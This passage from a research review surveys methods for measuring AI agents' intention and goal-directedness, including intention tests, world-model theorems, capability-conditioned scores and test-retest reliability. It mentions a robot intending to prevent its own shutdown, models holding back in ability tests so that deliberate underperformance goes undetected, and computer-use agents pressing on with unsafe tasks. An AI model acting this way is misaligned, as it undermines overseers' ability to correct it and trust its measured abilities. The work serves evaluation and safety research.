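With 21 traces, both figures reached their thresholds, and the method found evidence that the car had acted intentionally. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared this car with two others in the same situation. The first car's figures differ slightly from those above, presumably because the counterfactual traces are a random sample.

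| Car | Traces | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | No verdict |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

The second car's quotient settled at about 0.53, so more traces would probably not have produced a verdict. The verdicts on the other two cars depend on the thresholds. If the method had required a scope of 0.6, neither would have received a verdict at that point. The method also stops as soon as the averages pass the thresholds, which makes a borderline verdict more likely than if it used a fixed number of traces.

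Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method provides only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it doesn't show what the agent believes. A car with a faulty camera that drives straight at a pedestrian it hasn't detected would get the same quotient as a car aiming for the pedestrian. The method also requires an accurate model of everything relevant to the accident.

A high quotient can also come from a side effect. A car that drives as fast as possible to arrive on time may cause nearly as many collisions as a car that is trying to cause them. The quotient measures how close the policy comes to the most dangerous one, whatever the reason.

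### Intended effects and side effects

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases intention on the agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a test that researchers can apply to machine-learning systems. They guarantee the outcome whatever the agent does, then check whether some other action becomes just as good for the agent.

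In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −4, and he doesn't care about the car. The fire is then worth 6 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he were sure to get the insurance money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even if he knew it would happen.

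In symbols, an agent with policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y=Y_\pi}\right]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes has this property. The subscript means that $Y$ takes the values it would have had under $\pi$.

The test has to consider sets of outcomes because an agent can have several sufficient reasons to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man, Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Checking one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. If both deaths were guaranteed, he would have no reason to act, so he intended both. The rule about smaller sets excludes irrelevant side effects.

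The intentions that the test attributes to an agent also depend on which alternatives are considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at 1. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, another supports two schools and five clinics, and running either costs 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 8 to him. If the five schools were guaranteed whatever he chose, the other programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1, or 9, and he would switch. If only the four clinics were guaranteed, he would not switch. Under the test, he therefore intended to support only the schools. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he would switch only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so he intended to support both. An evaluator therefore needs a reason for choosing one set of alternatives over another.

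The choice of variables can also change which outcomes count as intended. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man, whose body stops it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the collision counts as intended but the death does not. If one variable covers both, the death counts as intended too.

Ward and colleagues fixed a different problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify the variables an agent intends to affect, then treat the best possible values of those variables as the intended outcomes. For example, a video recommender might score highest when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends this outcome even if it can't make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues consider each situation separately, and prove that under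 their definition an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world.

The test counts means as well as ends as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip this step if it already had them. It may also intend to prevent people from switching it off before it has fetched the coffee. Detecting such intentions is useful for safety, but the test doesn't show which outcome the robot wants for its own sake. MEG has the same limitation. *Discovering Agents* gives an algorithm that can separate means from ends by cutting causal links.

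### Testing intentions from behaviour

Calculating intention in this way requires the agent's utility function and beliefs, which an evaluator rarely has. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version, in which the evaluator guarantees the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and departs from its alternative policy only when it strictly gains.

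Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to the CoinRun agents. They placed the coin directly in front of each agent, which practically guaranteed that the agent would get it. The agent with the misgeneralised goal still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with coins in varied places no longer headed for the end, so it had intended to get the coin. A complete test would require guaranteeing every relevant combination of outcomes, which they consider infeasible.

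They also tried the method on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it intended to get the user medical help. In another conversation, GPT-4's instructions were to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

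Another result shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, so the test implies that it intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. An evaluator could check for this by mentioning the explosive without guaranteeing that the user knows how to make it.

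### World models in agents that adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They proved this by showing how to extract the model from the agent's choices.

In a simplified example, a mouse is better off going left in its usual maze, by an unknown amount $m$. In an altered maze, the experimenter has fixed every variable so that going right is better by exactly 1. The mouse learns that it will face the usual maze with probability $q$ and the altered one otherwise. If it switches from right to left when $q$ reaches 0.25, the expected advantages of left and right must be equal there, so 0.25$m$ = 0.75 × 1 and $m$ is 3. Repeating this with other alterations reveals the probabilities in the causal model.

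In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging environment. Here, a "world model" is an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The term has many other uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them.

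The theorem applies to an agent that receives a goal as an input. The goal may be a sequence of subgoals, and their number is the goal's depth, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy on goals of depth up to $n$, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Its policy then determines every transition probability $P$ to within

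$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if $P$ is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Quadrupling $n-1$ halves the bound. An agent with a 90% failure rate must still have an accurate model if it handles deep enough goals, but it needs a depth of 451 to match the bound that the agent with a 10% failure rate reaches at 51. The bound is less informative for rare events. If $P$ is 0.01, the error at depth 51 can be about 0.02, twice the true probability, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

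The evaluator extracts the model by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever sometimes delivers cheese, and a mouse has to press it ten times. The mouse can succeed by getting cheese at most $r$ times or by getting it more than $r$ times, and it must first turn left or right to show which it is aiming for. When $r$ is low, a mouse that knows the lever well aims for more than $r$. If it switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 7, the probability that a press delivers cheese must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. The range is narrower with more presses and wider for a less competent mouse, which may switch too early or too late.

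Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the extracted model still fell at roughly the rate the theorem would predict as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that if every goal concerns the very next state, even an optimal policy reveals nothing about the exact probabilities. The mouse needs to know which move is most likely to reach the cheese, but not how likely that move is to succeed. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that does well at only one fixed goal, such as a mouse that always runs to the same corner.

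The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and reach any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't fully see the current state and shows that goals combining only two alternatives are enough.

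Handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling a changed environment. Suppose a light and a bell always come on together. A mouse can plan for any goal involving them without knowing whether the light triggers the bell or the bell triggers the light. But if someone disconnects the bell, the mouse needs to know which one triggers the other to predict whether the light will still come on.

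Richens and colleagues make clear that the 2025 theorem does not determine how the agent stores the model or whether it plans with it. A huge table with the right move for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, although the agent would only be looking up moves. Conversely, an agent may have an accurate model but plan too badly to meet the theorem's conditions. Probing its activations could then reveal knowledge that is not evident from its choices.

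## Putting scores on a common scale

Measures of goal-directedness come in different units. MEG is a sum of logarithms, the intention quotient is a fraction, and an agent's return depends on the points the designer assigned to each outcome. Even scores in the same unit may not be comparable. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's share of optimal moves fell roughly linearly as its distance from the goal grew to 20 steps. By that measure, the agent would seem to become more goal-directed as it approached the goal.

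To compare scores, an evaluator picks one level of performance to count as 0 (the floor) and another to count as 1 (the ceiling):

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is usually the score of random behaviour or of the worst possible policy, and the ceiling is usually the score of the best possible policy or the best score the agent could get with its own abilities.

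### One mouse, three scores

The mouse that gets its cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19, which is 0.28 of the maximum of 0.69 for one choice between two moves. Random choice would get the cheese half the time, so the mouse's success above chance is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The worst policy never gets the cheese and the best always does, so the intention quotient is 0.8.

As an illustration, here are the same calculations for other mice:

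| Gets the cheese | MEG over its maximum | Success above chance | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A mouse that moves at random has an intention quotient of 0.5 because it does much better than a mouse that avoids the cheese. This score does not mean that the mouse is half goal-directed. The score is less misleading in a large maze, where random movement almost never reaches the cheese and so does little better than the worst policy.

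If random behaviour has an intention quotient of $\rho_0$, success above chance is $(\rho-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_0)$, so an evaluator can convert one scale into the other. MEG follows a curve instead, and near chance, doubling the mouse's lead over chance roughly quadruples its score, from 0.03 at 60% to 0.12 at 70%. This suits a measure of evidence, since a small lead is hard to distinguish from luck. But with a pass mark of 0.5, the 80% mouse would fail on MEG and pass on the other two scales.

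### Correcting for the number of decisions

A mouse that makes 100 moves with four options each can have a MEG of at most 100 log 4, or about 139. If it scores 10, its raw score is more than 50 times that of the 80% mouse, but only 0.07 of its maximum. Dividing by the maximum corrects for the length of the run and the number of options.

This correction depends on how the evaluator records actions. Suppose the 80% mouse can walk or run in either direction and picks its pace at random. If the evaluator records pace as well as direction, there are four actions instead of two. The raw MEG is still 0.19, but the maximum doubles to 1.39, so the corrected score falls from 0.28 to 0.14. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can depend on how coarse or fine the variables are. An evaluator should use the same list of actions for every agent and leave out distinctions that can't affect the goal.

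Another option is to divide an agent's MEG by that of an optimal policy in the same environment. In CliffWorld, this would give every optimal agent a score of 1, whether its goal region had one square (a raw score of 37.8) or three (16.8). This makes agents in different tasks easier to compare but hides how difficult each task was.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues weight the intention quotient by the scope of agency because some decisions matter much more than others. The weighted average equals the agent's total improvement over the worst policy divided by the total possible improvement. Suppose a mouse makes two choices that can each change its chance of getting the cheese by only 0.02, and picks the worse option both times. It then gains 0.81 at a junction where its choice can change the chance by 0.9. The three quotients are 0, 0 and 0.9, so their plain average is 0.3, but the weighted average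 is 0.81/0.94, or 0.86.

### Measuring against the agent's own abilities

If the ceiling is the best possible policy, an agent can score low because it lacks ability. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate this with a "cheese-craving stone" that can't move towards the cheese. They accept that accounting for ability could in theory solve the problem.

Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), the measure that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by using the agent's own abilities to set the ceiling:

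$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's actual return, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the return from random behaviour, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the return the agent would get if it made full use of its capabilities $c$. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, even if another agent could do much better. For the stone, $R_{\pi_c^*}$ equals $R_{\pi_0}$ and the formula is undefined, so the score should be reported as "not measurable" rather than 0.

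The choice of ceiling can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, random behaviour earns 10 points and the best possible policy earns 20:

| Agent | Return | Own ceiling | Score against the optimum | Score against own ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 16 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

B achieves more, but A uses more of its ability. The score against the optimum is GD multiplied by the share of the possible improvement that the agent is able to achieve. This is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for B.

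B is the better choice for this task today, but predicting what would happen if both agents became more capable also requires GD. If A's ceiling rose to 20 and its GD stayed at 0.8, A would earn 18 points and overtake B. This forecast assumes that GD is a stable property of the agent.

### The block-building experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested GD on language models in a simulated world of blocks. They used four tasks, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs per setting. They also separately tested the abilities that each task required.

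| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks with a noisy instrument and stack the two tallest | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Listing divisions, evaluating them, selecting the best |
| Plan and Execute | Find a good division and build it | The same three, plus building |
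| Combined Task | Measure the blocks, find a good division and build it | All five |

They estimated each model's ceiling by simulation. For Cognitive Effort, the simulation draws a number of divisions from the model's results on the listing test and picks that many at random. It gives each one an error drawn from the evaluation test and takes the division that looks best. It shifts this choice by an amount drawn from the selection test, to allow for mistakes in picking the best option. The return is the height of the lower tower, and the ceiling is the average return over many repetitions. The simulation for Plan and Execute adds building mistakes, and the one for the Combined Task also adds errors in the estimated heights.

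One run of Cognitive Effort had blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm. They can be divided into two towers in three ways, and the lower tower is always a single block. Raw height is a poor score because dividing the blocks at random gives an average lower-tower height of 7.88 cm, which is 84% of the best possible result.

Suppose a model typically generates only two of the three divisions but makes no other mistakes. Its ceiling is then 8.87 cm, the average for the better of two random divisions. If the model averages 8.6 cm, its GD is 0.72/0.99, or 0.73, while its score against the optimum is only 0.49.

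No model reached full GD on Information Gathering or the Combined Task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest overall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that GD reflects a general tendency.

GD also differed from performance. In Plan and Execute, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD because they built about as well in the full task as in the separate test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect builders when tested separately but did no better than the others in the full task, so their GD was lower.

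A model might do worse in the full task simply because the conversation is longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, since long conversations hurt its performance in the Combined Task with four or more blocks.

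These models are now far behind the best available, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The forum post *GDM paper* argues that the test was already nearly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. Such a test leaves little room to show that a later model is more goal-directed. More tedious tasks might help, since they give a model more opportunity to cut corners. For example, there are 15 ways to divide five blocks into two towers, but 511 ways to divide ten.

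The post also notes that GD works only for tasks that split cleanly into subtasks whose results predict performance on the whole. The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues found that models nearly always understood this, but in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first division might not be the best.

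### When a score exceeds 1

No agent can do better than its true ceiling, so a GD above 1 means the estimate is wrong. With few runs, the cause may be chance. Otherwise, the agent probably has abilities that the separate tests missed. Everitt and colleagues mention that a model may find the larger task more motivating, or may notice a mistake in one subtask while working on another.

Capping scores above 1 at 1 would hide evidence that the measured ceiling was too low. For example, if agent A's measured ceiling were 13 instead of 15, its return of 14 would give a GD of 1.33. But an agent can also hold back in the ability tests without scoring above 1. Suppose B's true ceiling is 20, but it holds back in the tests and its measured ceiling is 16. Its return of 16 then gives a GD of 1, although its true GD is 0.6.

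This limits one use that *GDM paper* suggests, treating unexpectedly low GD as a sign of deliberate underperformance. GD could reveal a model that underperforms only in the full task, but not one that underperforms equally everywhere. Small errors also have a large effect on GD when the floor and ceiling are close. If the floor is 10 and the ceiling 10.5, an error of 0.2 in the average return changes GD by 0.4.

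### Newer ways to separate effort from ability

Arghal and colleagues let their agent see the whole grid to make it easier to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. When language-model agents, including frontier models, could see only part of the grid, they did poorly and often backtracked needlessly, and it was hard to tell which of the two was the cause.

An evaluator can also keep the task the same and vary how much the prompt encourages effort. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt raised its performance on Information Gathering and the second lowered it, but even with encouragement the model performed far below its estimated maximum.

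Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten such prompts on five models in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. Prompts that called a task futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort and performance, as judged by another language model. Encouraging prompts, such as one promising $1,000, had mixed effects. Since the same model did the same tasks, a difference in ability can't explain the drop. But a model may treat "there is no point in trying hard" as an instruction to give a short answer. The result would then be evidence of obedience rather than motivation.

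The models also rated their motivation before each task. These ratings correlated with judged performance at 0.33 on average, but this is weaker evidence of effort because a model may report more motivation for tasks it is good at.

### One number or a profile

Even if planning depth, goal persistence and counterfactual sensitivity all run from 0 to 1, an average of the three depends on decisions that have nothing to do with the agents. Here are two invented agents:

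| Agent | Planning depth | Goal persistence | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 steps | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 steps | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If 10 steps counts as full planning depth, C scores 0.9 for depth and D scores 0.3. With equal weights, C leads by 0.60 to 0.57. If persistence gets half the weight and the other two measures get a quarter each, D leads by 0.63 to 0.55. If full depth is 20 steps instead, D leads with equal weights by 0.52 to 0.45. An agent leads under all positive weights only if it scores at least as high as the other on every measure and higher on at least one.

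The insurance premiums and legal ceilings that Boddy and Joseph propose would be simpler to apply with a single score. But a regulator could set a separate limit for each measure, which would prevent a low score for planning from offsetting a dangerously high score for persistence.

Combining the measures into a single number would be easier to justify if they were strongly correlated. Researchers can test this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain the correlations between many scores. Nahum and colleagues used it on the models' ratings of interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. The first three formed a "want" factor, and the other two formed an "able" factor. The factors had a correlation of 0.66, so they shared less than half of their variance, and an overall motivation score would lose a good deal of information.

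Adding scores together also assumes that more is always better, or always worse. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities, where more ability helps, from propensities, where both too much and too little can cause failure. They model the chance of success as

$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

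where $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the range that suits the task, $a$ sets how sharply success falls outside that range, and $A$ makes the highest probability 1. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

For example, an agent must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, but an agent that is too cautious takes the $10 and one that is too reckless chooses the 1% chance of $500. Goal persistence could work the same way, since giving up is sometimes the right decision.

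In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. This supports reporting the two separately, although the four propensities tested (colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge) did not include goal persistence or planning.

In some tests, a high score for pursuing the goal is bad. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks that were unsafe, infeasible or unreliable to carry out. On average, the agents showed an intention to go ahead anyway in 80.8% of cases. The study scored completion separately, and the two scores could rank models differently. Claude Opus 4 showed the intention less often than Claude Sonnet 4 (63.3% against 65.5%) but completed the task more often (38.9% against 35.5%). These differences are small, but a combined score would be hard to interpret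 because a low completion rate can come from incompetence as well as restraint.

Two recent proposals also favour profiles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates the complexity of an agent's goals, including the length of the plans they require, from how well the agent carries them out. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) argues for a common set of propensities, because profiles cannot be compared if researchers invent new propensities for each problem. To compare profiles of goal-directedness, researchers would also need to calculate each score using the same candidate goal, floor and ceiling for every agent.

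## Checking that a score repeats

A score on a common scale may still not repeat. Psychologists measure test-retest reliability by giving the same people the same test twice and seeing how well the results match. With a trained agent, an evaluator can repeat more than one thing, because they can freeze the agent, copy it or retrain it from scratch.

| What the evaluator repeats | What changes | What the comparison shows |
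|---|---|---|
| The same frozen policy in the same mazes | Chance events, such as slips on ice and the policy's own random moves | How noisy a single score is |
| The same frozen policy in new mazes of the same kind | The mazes as well | Whether the score depends on those particular mazes |
| The whole of training, from another random seed | The policy itself | Whether the training method reliably produces agents with this score |

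A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It can determine a network's initial weights and the order of its experiences in training.

A score that repeats under one kind of test may not repeat under another. A deterministic policy in a maze without chance events gets the same score every time, but it may score differently in other mazes. Suppose an evaluator trains ten mice from different seeds, and five always run to the cheese while five always run to the corner. Each mouse's score for reaching the cheese repeats perfectly, but five mice score 1 and five score 0, so the training method's average of 0.5 doesn't describe any of them.

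### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between agents:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose the variance between agents is 0.04 and the variance from all other sources is 0.02. The ICC is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.02), or 0.67. Averaging several independent runs divides the second variance by the number of runs, so with four runs the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.005), or 0.89.

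Averaging reduces only the noise that differs from run to run. If half of the 0.02 arises because certain mazes suit certain mice, averaging four runs in the same mazes does not reduce that half, and the ICC rises only to 0.76. The evaluator has to use new mazes for each run to reach 0.89.

The coefficient has two main versions. The consistency version ignores a shift that affects every agent equally, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction between a test that puts people in the same order twice and one that gives them the same values twice. If every agent scores 0.1 higher on the second set of mazes, their ranking still holds. But a regulator with a fixed legal limit would need absolute agreement, because the shift could put an agent over that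 limit.

A precise test can have a low ICC if the agents hardly differ. Suppose, in a second illustration, that all the mice reach the cheese almost every time, so their true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01. If the test's typical error is 0.02, the ICC is 0.0001/0.0005, or 0.2. The test in the first illustration had a higher ICC, 0.67, even though its typical error was 0.14, seven times as large.

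*Development and Validation of the IC3* describes a set of online tasks for detecting cognitive problems after a stroke. On eight tasks that many of the healthy participants found too easy, the correlation between scores from two sessions ranged from −0.05 to 0.36, although the group averages hardly changed. On nine tasks with more variation between people, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.77.

An evaluator should therefore also give the error in the units of the score. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this for an AI grader with the repeatability coefficient, which is $1.96\sqrt2$ times the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same target. Two scores for the same agent should differ by less than this amount 95% of the time. The coefficient is 0.39 in the first illustration and 0.06 in the second, so the second test is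 much better for checking whether one agent has changed, even though it is bad for ranking the agents.

The ICC is an estimate, and a small sample leaves it very uncertain. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports retests of 50 people on a four-option gambling task. The tendency to repeat a choice after a win had an ICC of 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.65. Ten trained agents would usually give a wider interval.

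### Retests of people

The two-step task, which tests whether a player takes account of how a reward came about, has long been used with human players. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) analysed data from 554 young people who played it twice, about 18 months apart. The table shows how strongly their scores from the two sessions correlated. A higher weight $w$ means that a player's choices were more model-based.

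| Score | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based score, separate fit for each person | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Model-based score, hierarchical fit | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.46 |
| Weight $w$, separate fit for each person | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Weight $w$, hierarchical fit | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Common factor behind choices and reaction times | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.78 |

A hierarchical fit estimates everyone's scores together and pulls noisy ones towards the group average. The result in the last row also uses reaction times, because planners tend to respond faster after a common transition than after a rare one. That result is a correlation between two factors that a statistical model has already separated from much of the noise, so an individual's ordinary score may not repeat nearly as well.

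Some of the instability probably reflected real change in the players, who were aged 14 to 24 at the first session. The separately fitted score's correlation between sessions was 0.41 for players who came back within 18 months and 0.13 for those who came back later. But the score was also noisy within a single session. When Shahar and colleagues compared odd and even trials, its reliability was only 0.52, or 0.81 with a hierarchical fit.

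They attribute much of this noise to how the score combines four probabilities of repeating a choice. Each of the four was reasonably stable after 200 trials, but subtracting one measurement from another removes what they share and keeps the noise of both. For example, if two measurements each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, their difference has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5. Many scores for agents are also differences, including the devaluation index, goal drift and the grader gap. An evaluator should check the reliability of the difference as well as that of the two rates being subtracted.

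More trials would make the choice score more reliable. Shahar and colleagues estimated that good reliability within a session requires about 350 trials, but 25 of the 31 earlier studies they found used 201 or fewer.

Reliability was higher in a study with a shorter gap and a different version of the task. Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, turned the task into a phone game about shooting diamonds. Among 423 people who played at least 400 rounds, the ICC between the first 200 rounds and the next 200 was 0.63 (interval 0.57 to 0.67), with an average gap of six days. These players had chosen to come back, so they may not be typical.

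Donegan and colleagues also gave 57 people both the game and the traditional task, which is the human equivalent of testing a frozen policy on new mazes. Each version had a reliability of about 0.8 within a session, but scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.40 (0.16 to 0.60). A standard correction for the noise in each version raises the correlation only to about 0.5. A score that repeats well on one test may therefore be much worse at predicting behaviour on another test of the same ability.

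Published coefficients can also differ because of how researchers calculate them. Donegan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which estimates for the two-step task ranged from −0.10 to 0.91, with a median of 0.45, depending on analytic choices. In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019) tested 20 people once a week for five weeks and used the ICC for an average of sessions, which is higher than the ICC for one session. For example, an ICC of 0.95 for the average of five sessions would correspond to about 0.79 for a single session. Verbal labels differ too. Grosskurth and colleagues call anything above 0.75 excellent, while Schaaf and colleagues reserve that word for 0.9 and above.

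Hierarchical models often raise reliability, but not always. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, modelling both sessions together raised the average reliability from 0.43 to 0.64, but the reliability of three of the four parameters from one task stayed at zero with every method. *Test–Retest Reliability of Computational Parameters Versus Manifest Behavior for Decisional Flexibility* compared model-based estimates with simple counts of behaviour in 179 adults, some of whom had psychotic disorders. The model estimates had ICCs of 0.30 to 0.61, which was not meaningfully better than the 0.24 to 0.54 for the counts.

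Shahar and colleagues warn that the group average used in a hierarchical fit may make a score more stable but less valid. In an evaluation of AI agents, the fit could pull the score of the one agent with an unusual goal towards the scores of the others.

Scores on other planning tests can repeat fairly well. In the Tower of London, a puzzle that people solve by moving balls between pegs, *A novel index to measure pre‐planning in the Tower of London task* reports an ICC of 0.73 for a new measure of planning before the first move. Questionnaire scores often repeat more closely than scores on behavioural tasks. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* reports averages of 0.80 for surveys and 0.45 for tasks. But a language model could give the same rating of its own motivation every time without that rating having any connection to what it does, so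 repeatability alone does not make self-reports the better choice for language models.

### Why the human figures do not carry over

A person who returns after six days may be tired or may have worked out a better strategy, but a frozen policy does not change between tests. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* reports that simulated players whose characteristics never changed had nearly perfect ICCs for every characteristic measured, well above those of real people.

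An evaluator can also collect far more data from a machine than from a person. Shahar and colleagues simulated players with known values of $w$, then estimated $w$ from their choices. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.61 after 200 trials, 0.82 after 1,000 and 0.97 after 5,000. A simulated agent can finish 5,000 trials quickly. With that much data, most of the remaining uncertainty about a frozen agent comes from the choice of tasks and from training.

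The human coefficients also depend on how much the people tested differ from one another. Twenty copies of one algorithm trained from different seeds may differ very little, while a mixture of random, model-free and model-based agents will differ a lot. The same test would have a low ICC in the first group and a high one in the second, so an evaluator can't reuse a coefficient measured on people, or even on another set of agents.

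### Repeated runs of artificial agents

A language-model agent's results can vary a lot between runs of the same configuration. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, with 432 configurations per task and five runs of each configuration. The configurations differed in the language model, time limit, instructions and other settings. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

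The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single run was 0.46, even without the runs that scored little better than a trivial answer, so more than half of the variance came from differences between runs of the same configuration. The recommended number of runs for comparing configurations is about five, which raises the ICC to 0.81 by the averaging formula, but each configuration's average was still quite uncertain.

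This study did not score unfinished runs and excluded them from the ICC. Doing the same in a test of goal persistence would be a serious mistake, because an agent that gave up in four runs out of five would keep only the score from the run it finished.

An ICC may also measure something other than what the evaluator wants to know. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. These ICCs compare the variance between questions with the variance between repeated attempts at the same question. A high value therefore shows that an agent reliably does better on some questions than on others, but not that the ranking of agents would repeat.

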